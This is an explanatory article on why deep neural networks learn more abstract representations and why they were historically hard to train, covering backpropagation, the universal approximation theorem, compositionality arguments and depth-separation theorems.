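# Why deeper neural networks learn more abstract representations, and why they were hard to train

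## What a deep network is, and the two questions about depth

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar computations, with adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. The computations are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer works on the results of the one before. A network with many layers is called deep, and deep networks underlie most current systems that recognise images and speech or generate text. Researchers have long expected later layers to respond to more abstract things than earlier ones, such as whole objects rather than spots of light and dark. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, most of those who tried networks with more than one or two layers between input and output found that they did worse than shallower ones. Depth therefore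 raises two questions. Do extra layers yield more abstract features, and if so, why? And why did deep networks usually learn so badly?

### Units, layers and activation functions

The basic element is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers x₁, x₂, … by a weight, then adds up the products and one more adjustable number, the bias b. It passes the sum, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, through a fixed function f, the activation function, and outputs f(z). Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. If h is the list of outputs from one layer, the next layer computes f(Wh + b), where W is a table with one row of weights for each unit and b is now a list of biases. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

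The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of a network is the number of its layers. The usual count leaves out the raw input but includes the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth two. Bengio counted this way in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009), a survey that set out the case for depth, and pointed out that the count depends on what one treats as a single step. The formula x · sin(ax + b) has depth four if the steps are multiplications, additions and sines, and it would have a different depth if each step were an artificial neuron. A feature is any quantity inside the network that responds to some property of the input, and a layer's representation of an input is the list of values the layer computes for it.

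The activation function has to be nonlinear. If f passed z along unchanged, three layers would compute y = W₃W₂W₁x, and the product of three weight matrices is a single weight matrix. As Grosse taught students at Toronto in *CSC321 Lecture 5*, a deep linear network can therefore express only what a single linear layer can. Three nonlinear activation functions matter most in the history of deep networks.

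| Name | Formula | Range | Where it is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (logistic) | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | nearly flat for large positive and large negative z |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −1 to 1 | nearly flat for large positive and large negative z |
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 0 upwards | exactly flat for negative z, slope 1 for positive z |

A unit is saturated when its sum z falls where the activation function is nearly flat, so its output hardly changes when z does. Sigmoid and tanh were the standard activation functions for decades. By 2015, ReLU had become the most popular, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in a *Nature* review that networks with many layers typically learn much faster with it.

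In the plainest design every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Three other designs come up often.

A convolutional network, used mostly for images, connects each unit only to a small patch of the previous layer. It applies the same weights at every position, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the image. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts.

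A recurrent network goes through a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. If each step is counted as a layer, it is a very deep network with the same weights in every layer.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in a text. In each layer, an attention step adds to each list a weighted mix of the numbers in other lists, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. A small ordinary network then transforms each list separately.

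### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs examples with known answers through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and averages these errors into a single number, the training error. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the training error changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and then repeats the process, in practice using a few examples at a time. Afterwards, researchers measure the test error, which is the error on examples not used in training. A network can fail by not fitting its training examples, or by fitting them but doing badly on new ones. Explanations of why deep networks were hard to train differ on which of these failures they address.

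According to LeCun and colleagues, a typical deep system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights. Finding each weight's slope by nudging the weights one at a time would take hundreds of millions of runs of the network. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. A network with a single unit in each layer is enough to show how.

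Take a chain of four layers without biases. From the input x it computes h₁ = f(w₁x), h₂ = f(w₂h₁), h₃ = f(w₃h₂) and finally the output y = f(w₄h₃). Write z₁ to z₄ for the four weighted sums, and let the error be E = ½(y − t)², where t is the right answer. For each unit, define the error signal δ as the slope of E with respect to that unit's sum z. At the output it is

δ₄ = (y − t) · f′(z₄),

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. One layer down, a small change in z₃ alters h₃ by f′(z₃) times as much, and that change alters z₄ by a further factor of w₄. Hence

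δ₃ = f′(z₃) · w₄ · δ₄,

and the same rule gives δ₂ from δ₃ and δ₁ from δ₂. Since w₁ multiplies x, its own slope is x · δ₁. Substituting all the way back gives

∂E/∂w₁ = x · f′(z₁) · [w₂ f′(z₂)] · [w₃ f′(z₃)] · [w₄ f′(z₄)] · (y − t).

Each bracket is a weight times a slope, and there is one for every layer after the first, so a chain of fifty layers has forty-nine brackets.

For example, let f be ReLU, x = 2, t = 1, and the weights 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 0.5. The first three units then output 1, 1.5 and 3, and the last outputs 1.5, so the error is 0.125. All the slopes f′ are 1, so the formula gives 2 · 1.5 · 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.35. With the other weights unchanged, the output becomes 1.05 and the error falls to about 0.001.

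The calculation works the same way for wider layers, but with more terms. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) gives equations for layers of any width, in which a unit's error signal is its slope f′ times a weighted sum of the error signals in the next layer. The slope for a first-layer weight is therefore a sum of many products, one for each path from that weight to the output, and each product has its own string of brackets. A long product easily becomes tiny or enormous, and one of the main explanations of why deep networks were hard to train starts from this fact.

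### What "abstract" means

Bengio's example is the category "man". Photographs of men can differ greatly pixel by pixel, because the men stand, sit, face away, or appear in shadow. If every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the images of men fill a tangled region that need not be in one piece. No simple rule about individual pixels identifies this region. A system that detects edges, then local shapes, then parts of bodies has a better chance. Bengio calls abstractions low-level when they are tied directly to particular percepts. Higher-level ones are "more abstract" because their link to percepts is more remote and runs through intermediate abstractions. Besides categories of object, he counts facts as abstractions, such as a sentence being in the past tense or something in a video moving at two metres per second.

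An abstract feature in this sense stays the same across inputs that look very different, and it depends on the raw input only through intermediate features. A feature can have one of these properties without the other. Because of how the network is wired, every feature in a tenth layer depends on the pixels through nine earlier layers. Later layers are therefore automatically more abstract by that half of the definition, but we have to measure whether their features also stay constant across superficial differences.

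Constancy alone is also easy to achieve, since a unit that always outputs zero has it. LeCun and colleagues illustrate what else is needed with Samoyeds, a white and rather wolf-like breed of dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common as pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. A useful representation has to ignore differences in pose and place but respond to the differences between a Samoyed and a wolf. LeCun and colleagues argue that a classifier working directly on the raw pixels could not do both. For decades engineers got around this by designing the features by hand.

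### One hidden layer is enough in principle

The universal approximation theorem implies that even a shallow network can represent something as intricate as "man", so the advantage of depth must have another explanation. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which credits the theorem to the mathematician George Cybenko, states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere on the set.

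With one input, it is easy to see why. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight is almost a step from 0 to 1, at a point set by its bias. Subtracting one step from another gives a flat-topped bump. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights, side by side, can closely approximate any continuous curve.

Cybenko proved this in 1989 for sigmoid-shaped activation functions. According to *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024), the most general version is by Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, who proved that a continuous activation function gives a one-hidden-layer network this power if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree. If f(z) = z², for example, every unit computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it qualifies.

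"Some network" can mean a very large one. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) gives numbers of hidden units that suffice. For polynomials of degree d in n inputs, the number is (n + d)! / (n! d!). A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so about 81 million units suffice for polynomials of degree three. For continuous functions in general, the sufficient number grows like (1/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the tolerance. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number by 2ⁿ, which has 237 digits for the same image. These numbers are perhaps far larger than necessary, and a particular function may need many fewer units.

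The same paper also proves that the theorem still holds, with probability one, when the first-layer weights are drawn at random from a suitable range and never trained. So a wide enough network can approximate any function the theorem covers without learning any features in its hidden layer, abstract or otherwise.

The question about abstraction is therefore about efficiency, since depth does not let networks approximate any new continuous functions. A deep network may need fewer units and weights than a shallow one, and if Bengio is right that each adjustable element needs examples to tune it, the deep network may also need less training data. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

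### Why the training trouble was a puzzle

Attempts to train deep networks before 2006 mostly gave discouraging results. Bengio reported in 2009 that researchers had obtained good results with one or two hidden layers, but that training deeper networks "consistently yielded poorer results". He also wrote that nobody had reported a successful attempt before 2006, though there were a few exceptions, such as the eight-layer network that Alexey Ivakhnenko trained layer by layer in 1971. Bengio's evidence combined published comparisons from 2007 and 2009 with what he called "many unreported negative observations", so it is hard to tell how large the effect was in earlier decades. LeCun and colleagues recall that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, and that learning many stages of features with little built-in knowledge was widely thought infeasible.

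The failure was odd because the deeper network can represent more functions. Bengio noted that a network with k + 1 layers can easily represent what a network with k layers can, so a good solution existed but training did not find it.

Convolutional networks trained well with several layers throughout the years when other deep networks were hard to train. By the late 1990s, a system built on one was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Bengio wrote that the reasons they trained well had "yet to be really clarified". Any explanation of why deep networks were hard to train has to be consistent with this exception.

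In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made backpropagation widely known and reported that hidden units came to represent important features of the task. Twenty years later Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), revived interest in depth by training a network one layer at a time, without labels, and then adjusting the whole network. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio traced part of the difficulty of training deep networks to activation functions and starting weights. A year later Glorot et al., in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep ReLU networks with plenty of labelled data could reach their best performance without first being trained on unlabelled data. In 2012 a deep convolutional network almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods in the ImageNet contest, in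 which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. By 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, were training networks of 152 layers, using connections that add the input of a group of layers to its output.

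## The case that concepts are built from simpler parts

One hidden layer is enough in principle, so a defence of depth has to explain why several layers would do the same work more efficiently. The best-known explanation, from Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, is that edges make up shapes, shapes make up parts and parts make up objects, so a network whose layers follow the same order can learn a part once and use it for many objects. In LeCun and colleagues' description of a network trained on photographs, units in the first layer respond to edges at particular places and angles, units in the second to small arrangements of edges, and units in the third to larger combinations that match parts of familiar objects. Later layers detect the objects. Speech and text have a similar order, from sounds through syllables and words to sentences. The network learns all of these features during training, without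 engineers designing them.

The argument makes three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true. The first is that a deep network reuses its features. The second is that the features combine freely, so a few of them can describe a great many inputs. The third is that, because of reuse and free combination, the network needs fewer training examples.

### Reuse

The edge and part detectors that help a network recognise a man also help it with many other visual tasks. If a network learns several tasks from one pool of features, examples of every task help to tune each shared feature. Bengio described the gain as proportional to the number of tasks, and noted that it recurs at every level, because the shared features can themselves be built from a common pool of simpler ones.

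Simple arithmetic shows how large the saving can be. Take a product of ten sums,

(a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂) … (a₁₀ + b₁₀).

The product (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₁₀ + b₁₀) takes 10 additions and 9 multiplications to compute. Multiplied out, it has one term for every way of choosing a or b from each bracket, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms. Computing each term separately and adding them up takes 9,216 multiplications and 1,023 additions, with a₁a₂ appearing in 256 of the terms. With twenty brackets, the factored form needs 20 additions and 19 multiplications, while the expanded form has more than a million terms. Bengio used a polynomial of this kind to compare a deep circuit, which alternates layers of sums and products, with a two-layer circuit that has to list the terms.

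Computer chips have the same trade-off. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives the example of adding two N-digit binary numbers. Adding digit by digit and carrying takes a number of steps and components proportional to N. A circuit with only two layers of logic gates may need a number of gates that grows like 2ᴺ, which is why engineers build adders with many layers.

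A circuit can reuse intermediate results only when the function has shared parts. If each of the 1,024 terms has its own arbitrary coefficient, any circuit that computes the sum needs about 1,024 adjustable numbers, however many layers it has. Bengio and LeCun accepted this point, writing, "Not all functions can be decomposed in this way". They expected the useful ones to decompose because people and animals learn simple concepts first and express later ones in terms of them. If concepts did not form a hierarchy, they argued, people could learn new ones in any order. This is evidence about human learning, and it bears only indirectly on whether functions of photographs or speech decompose.

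### Features that combine freely

A distributed representation describes an input by several features that can be present together. The alternative is to give each possible input, or each cluster of similar inputs, its own unit. Representing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 takes 1,024 units with one unit per number, but only ten with binary notation. In general, n yes-or-no features allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, though some may be impossible. For example, three straight lines across a plane give three yes-or-no features, each recording which side of a line a point is on, but the lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, not eight.

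Building concepts from simpler parts lets a network respond sensibly to combinations it has never seen. Older language models counted how often each short sequence of words occurred. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, and because these models treated every word as a separate item, nothing they recorded about "Tuesday" helped with "Wednesday". According to LeCun and colleagues, a network trained to predict the next word in news stories represents those two words with very similar lists of numbers. Much of what it learns from sentences about one day therefore carries over to the other.

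Features that can be freely combined help a learner only when each contributes to the answer in some regular way. If ten yes-or-no features describe an input and the right answer is an arbitrary function of their 1,024 combinations, the learner has to see every combination, so the compact description doesn't reduce the number of examples it needs.

This claim alone does not favour depth, since a network with a single hidden layer already has a distributed representation. LeCun and colleagues treat stacking layers as a second exponential advantage, separate from the free combination of features, and say both depend on the data having "an appropriate componential structure".

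### The comparison with stored examples

In the 2000s the main rivals of neural networks were kernel machines, which compare a new input with stored training examples. The output is

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …,

where x₁, x₂, … are the stored examples, training sets b and the α's, and the kernel K measures similarity. The usual choice was the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²). It is close to 1 when x lies near xᵢ and close to 0 when x lies far away, and σ sets what counts as near.

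A function makes a bump each time it rises above some level and falls back along a straight line through the space of inputs. Bengio reports a result, from work with LeCun, that the number of examples a Gaussian kernel machine needs to learn a function grows in proportion to the number of bumps. Each stored example affects the output only in its own neighbourhood, so every bump needs its own examples. A sine wave with a thousand peaks therefore takes on the order of a thousand examples, although a short formula describes it completely.

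Images produce many bumps. As a letter W slides sideways across a picture, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A capital U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels away. Bengio and LeCun counted six ways of distorting a letter by shifting, turning, stretching and slanting it. With ten templates for each, covering every combination for one letter in one style of handwriting would take a million templates.

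A measure of similarity that ignored shifts and distortions would remove the problem. Bengio and LeCun replied that almost fifty years of research had not produced a satisfactory one even for handwritten digits, and that a measure made for digits might be useless elsewhere. They concluded that the machine should learn its features. But the result about bumps does not apply to a network with one trained hidden layer, because its units respond across large regions of the input space. The kernel argument therefore supports learned features, but the case for several layers of them still depends on reuse.

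### A theorem for functions built as trees

Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio made the claim about reuse exact for one family of functions. In Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), *Why and When Can Deep*, the main example has eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃( h₂₁( h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₂₂( h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

The functions are arranged like the matches in a knockout tournament. Each h takes two inputs and outputs one number, so n inputs need n − 1 functions, which is seven here.

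The theorem uses three quantities. The number of inputs is n, and each input lies between −1 and 1. The tolerance ε is the largest error allowed anywhere. The smoothness m is the number of times one can differentiate the function with continuous results, where the sizes of the function and of all these derivatives must add up to no more than 1. For activation functions that are smooth and not polynomials, the number of units that suffices is of the order of

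- ε^(−n/m) for a network with one hidden layer, and
- (n − 1) ε^(−2/m) for a deep network wired like the tree.

With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10⁸ (100 million) units and the deep one about 7 × 10² = 700. Both figures leave out constant factors not specified in the theorem.

The proof applies the shallow formula to each h separately. A function of two inputs takes about ε^(−2/m) units, and the tree has n − 1 such functions. Errors don't grow much on the way up the tree, because the limit on the derivatives keeps each h from magnifying the errors in its inputs. An error of ε at every node adds up to at most 3ε after the three levels of the example. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at the top therefore requires each node to be accurate to about 0.033. This raises the deep network's figure from 700 to about 6,300 units, still far below the shallow network's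 100 million.

The advantage disappears for very smooth functions. With m = 8 and the other values unchanged, the formulas give 10 units for the shallow network and about 12 for the deep one, so which network is smaller would depend on the constants.

The unit count given for shallow networks is the best possible for smooth functions of n variables in general, but deep networks can approximate some tree-structured functions with far fewer units. Adding eight numbers in pairs forms a tree, but a single weighted sum gives the same result. Poggio and colleagues point out that depth doesn't help with addition, and that multiplication is the typical case where it does. Proving that no small shallow network can approximate a particular function takes a different kind of theorem, called a depth separation.

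The comparison also favors the deep network because its wiring already contains the tree. A network with extra connections can still represent the function, but it has more weights to train, and the theorem does not cover whether gradient descent would find the right weights.

Poggio and colleagues also trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network used the same weights at every position, and the other used separate weights for each position. Both clearly beat fully connected networks with two and five layers, so depth alone was not enough, and connecting each unit to a small patch mattered more than sharing weights. The experiment included no shallow network with local connections, so it cannot show how much the extra layers added to them.

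### From fewer units to fewer examples

Bengio linked size to data on the grounds that every adjustable element needs examples to tune it. *I-theory on depth vs width* (Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco, 2015) made the link with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Standard guarantees about performance on new examples need more data as this number rises. The paper puts it at about 5(d − 1)² for a tree of squaring units with d inputs, and about (2d)! / (d! d!) for a single layer that covers all polynomials of the same degree. With 16 inputs, that is about 1,125 for the tree and 601 million for the single layer.

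Modern networks make this step of the argument doubtful. Many have far more weights than training examples, and by the classical theory they should memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, point out that they often do well anyway, and that the classical guarantees are uninformative for families of functions this large. Deep networks may still need fewer examples for a task made of reusable parts, but their smaller number of units does not prove this if a very large network can also learn from few examples.

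### Is the world built this way?

All three claims assume that the functions worth learning decompose into simpler ones. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged this assumption. They cited David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method does well on every kind of data. Each method therefore has to favour some functions over others, and theirs favours functions with several levels. Bengio also conceded that theorems showing that some functions need enormous logic circuits when there are too few layers "do not prove" that vision or language needs depth.

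Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) give an argument from physics in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* A greyscale picture of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each form, yet networks with at most millions of weights can tell them apart. The rules people want to learn must therefore be very unusual, and Lin and colleagues argue that physical laws make them so.

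Part of their argument concerns the size of networks. Physicists treat the negative logarithm of an input's probability, given its category, as an energy called a Hamiltonian. In physics, this is usually a polynomial of degree two to four, often links only neighbouring quantities, and often has the same form everywhere. For a thousand successive readings of air pressure from a microphone, a general polynomial of degree two has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, three do. A network that can compute these energies needs only one more layer to turn them into probabilities for the categories.

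The other part concerns depth. Lin and colleagues describe data as produced by a chain of steps, each depending only on the one before. In their example, the choice of cat or dog leads to a colour, shape and posture, which lead to a flat image, which is then randomly shifted, resized and given a background. They prove that the best possible inference can go back up the chain one step at a time. At each step, some function shortens the current summary of the image, keeping everything relevant to the next level up and dropping the rest. The summaries therefore become less and less sensitive to background, position and size. This is close to a derivation of abstract features in the sense defined earlier.

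A network that does all the steps at once can need far more units than one that does them in sequence. Lin and colleagues show that a deep network can multiply n numbers with about 4n units, while a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ. For 32 numbers, that is about 128 units versus 4.3 billion.

The proof shows that the backward steps exist, but not that each one can be computed efficiently, and Lin and colleagues claim efficiency only where the individual steps are efficient. A cipher, for example, scrambles a message through a series of simple operations that nobody can feasibly undo without the key. Lin and colleagues also call their cat-and-dog example deliberately over-simplified, and they accept that data can lose their simple form when some variables are not recorded.

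Poggio and colleagues objected that their own theorem does not support this argument. The theorem requires functions that each take a few inputs, but a step that undoes part of the chain may need the whole image. They also argued that calling images compositional is misleading, because the same photograph can be used for tasks that decompose and tasks that don't. They conjectured instead that the problems people pose may reflect how the brain is wired. A neuron cannot connect to every point of an image, so brains have to work by local steps. If they are right, depth should help most with the questions people naturally ask, but not necessarily with every pattern in nature. They described the arguments on both sides as not yet rigorous.

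*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis written from a physicist's point of view, treats locality and compositionality as the two key principles behind deep learning. Batterman and Woodward look for the relevant structure in the images themselves, using photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. Contrast in these pictures falls as the detail gets finer, following a power law, so the statistics look the same at any magnification. Batterman and Woodward explain this by smooth patches with sharp boundaries, which occur at every scale.

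This is direct evidence that natural images have structure at many levels. But it concerns pixels, and a rule that sorts images into categories need not have the same levels. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks succeed by detecting correlations among groups of three or more pixels, and they allow that these patterns may be too intricate to match any category people recognise. If so, a deep network could use the world's structure at every scale without its middle layers representing anything like a wheel or an ear.

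## What mathematics proves about the power of extra layers

Even if a deep network saves units by reusing features, a small shallow network might represent the same function in some other way. A depth separation rules this out for a particular function by proving that a small deep network can represent it but any shallower network must be very large. Several such proofs exist, and they differ in how strange the function is, which inputs are considered, and how closely the shallow network has to match the function.

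### Parity and logic circuits

The oldest depth separations concern logic circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit computes parity with a layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, and each AND gate can take any of the bits or their negations as input. The OR gate outputs 1 whenever any AND gate does, so every AND gate must output 0 for strings with an even number of ones. If an AND gate ignored one of the bits, flipping that bit in a string for which the gate outputs 1 would change the parity but not the gate's output. Every AND gate must therefore take all n bits as input, so it outputs 1 for exactly one string. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings have odd parity, the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

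A deeper circuit can combine the bits in pairs. The parity of two bits a and b is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates. Computing the parity of 20 bits takes 19 such steps, or 76 gates, in five rounds.

Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute the parity of n bits, so no power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, is enough as n grows. Håstad also proved that for each k, some function has a small circuit of depth k but needs exponentially many gates at depth k − 1.

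A neural network can compute parity with one small hidden layer, as Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. With n input bits, the layer has n units, and the kth unit outputs 1 if at least k bits are ones and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, and so on. If s of the bits are ones, the first s units are on, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with s terms, which is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. For 20 bits, 20 hidden units therefore replace half a million logic gates. A unit that adds up its inputs can count, which an AND gate cannot, so we can conclude little about neural networks from a theorem about logic circuits until someone proves it again for units that add.

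### Folding a line

Matus Telgarsky did this for ReLU networks in 2015, with a function of a single number and a proof that needs only counting. The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is at most ½, and to 2 − 2x otherwise, so its graph climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. Two ReLUs compute it:

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½).

Up to x = ½, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 2x. Beyond that point, the second term subtracts 4x − 2, which leaves 2 − 2x.

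Applying the map to its own output gives a graph with four straight pieces instead of two. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces. Each application takes one hidden layer of two ReLUs, since the next layer's weights can include the factors 2 and −4. The whole sawtooth therefore takes k hidden layers and 2k units.

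With one hidden layer, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs of x. The graph of each ReLU is straight except for one bend, so a sum of m of them has at most m bends and at most m + 1 straight pieces. The layer therefore needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units to produce 2ᵏ pieces. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one has at least 1,048,575.

The same counting argument applies to the depths in between. Suppose the graph of each unit in a layer has at most p pieces. A weighted sum of m such graphs has at most mp pieces, and applying a ReLU to the sum can cut each piece in two where it crosses zero. A layer of m units therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2m. For the sawtooth with k = 20, this gives a minimum of 1,024 units with two hidden layers and 64 with four, so the first few extra layers provide nearly all of the saving. A few extra layers are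 not enough for a longer sawtooth. With k = 200, four hidden layers need more than two quadrillion units, while 200 layers need 400.

The proof also covers networks that only approximate the sawtooth. At the points 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ and so on up to 1, the sawtooth is alternately 0 and 1. A network whose error is always less than ½ must therefore cross the level ½ between each point and the next, which makes 2ᵏ crossings. One straight piece crosses at most once, so the network still needs at least 2ᵏ pieces. Requiring only a small average error doesn't help either, because a network with far fewer pieces misses most of the teeth.

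The argument relies on a very steep function. Each fold doubles the slope, so after 20 folds a change of one millionth in x can swing the output from 0 to 1. It is hard to think of a practical task that requires such steepness. The argument also compares a depth that grows with k to one that stays fixed. For two fixed depths, such as three and four hidden layers, counting pieces shows only a polynomial saving.

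### A function of the input's length

Eldan and Shamir found an exponential gap between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two. They used a function of d inputs that depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector, √(x₁² + … + x_d²).

A network with two hidden layers can easily approximate such a function. In the first layer, a group of units for each input approximates the square of that input. Adding up the groups gives the squared length, a single number, and the second layer approximates the required function of that number. A width of the order of d^4.75 is enough. Eldan and Shamir proved that a network with one hidden layer has an average squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d. The result holds for ReLU, sigmoid and nearly every other activation function, however large the shallow network's weights are.

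The proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a mixture of waves, each with its own direction and frequency. A unit in the first hidden layer responds to one weighted sum of the inputs, so its output changes only along the direction of its weights, and all its waves lie on a single line through the origin. The waves of a network with m such units lie on m of these lines. Weighting by how likely each input is thickens the lines into tubes. Far from the origin, m thin tubes in d dimensions cover only a fraction of about m · e⁻ᵈ of all directions. A function that depends only on the input's length has waves spread evenly over all directions. Eldan and Shamir chose such a function with much of its content at high frequencies, far from the origin, where the tubes miss almost all of it.

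High frequencies make the function oscillate, and the proof also relies on inputs that are sometimes very far from the origin. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) examines how this limits the result. Rescaling can trade a function's steepness against the required accuracy or the size of the region the inputs come from, so a fair comparison has to fix all three. If the steepest slope is a constant and most inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, Eldan and Shamir's theorem shows only that a small shallow network cannot get its error below about 1/d⁵, where d is the number of input variables. For d = 100, that is one part in ten billion, leaving out constant factors. A small shallow network that was accurate to one per cent would not contradict the theorem.

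Safran and colleagues showed that a second hidden layer can help even when the function has bounded slope and its inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. Networks with two hidden layers of polynomial width can approximate the function they studied as closely as one likes, but a network with one hidden layer cannot get its error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponentially large. The function comes from the problem of deciding whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a one is odd. Hajnal and co-workers had already proved that a small circuit with two layers of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, cannot solve this problem exactly if its weights are moderate.

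Safran and colleagues extend the result from exact answers to approximate ones by randomly scrambling the two strings in a way that keeps the right answer the same. If a shallow network were right on most inputs, it would be right on most scrambled versions of any one input. Adding up the answers of many copies, each with its own scrambling, would then give a shallow network that is right on every input, which is impossible.

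Two other results describe cases where one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough. It can approximate functions of the input's length when steepness, accuracy and region are all fixed. A theorem by Hsu and co-workers, cited by Safran and colleagues, shows that when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, it can also approximate every function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy, even if its first-layer weights are random. The hard inputs in the 2024 theorem instead cluster around exponentially many separate points. The mathematical case for a second hidden layer is sound, but it depends on data with a great deal of fine structure, and nobody has shown that photographs or sentences have this kind of structure.

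### Computing the maximum exactly

Other work studies which functions a ReLU network can compute exactly, rather than approximately. These are exactly the functions whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps. With a single input, the graphs are the zigzag lines of the previous examples. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every such piecewise-linear function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear expressions. Therefore, if a given number of hidden layers is enough to find the largest of n + 1 numbers, it is also enough to compute every piecewise-linear function of n inputs.

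A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers with one hidden layer, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and a itself is ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). The obvious method for n numbers is to compare them in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs, and so on until one is left. Each round takes one hidden layer, so the network needs about log₂ n of them. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network could compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers.

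Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues (2025), in *Better neural network expressivity*, refuted the conjecture. A tournament among five numbers takes three rounds, but their network has only two hidden layers. It computes

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

where each of the nine terms is a maximum of a few sums of pairs of inputs. For example, R₁₃ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, and P₁ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂ and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄). Suppose that x₁ is the largest input. Then P₁ equals 2x₁, while P₂ equals R₂₃, P₃ equals R₁₃, P₄ equals R₁₄ and Q equals R₂₄. Eight terms cancel, and half of 2x₁ remains. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and five plus signs against four minus signs leave x₅. The formula treats the other inputs in the same way as x₁.

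Bakaev and colleagues used this trick repeatedly to show that every piecewise-linear function of n inputs needs at most ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a thousand inputs that is 8 layers, compared with 10 for the tournament.

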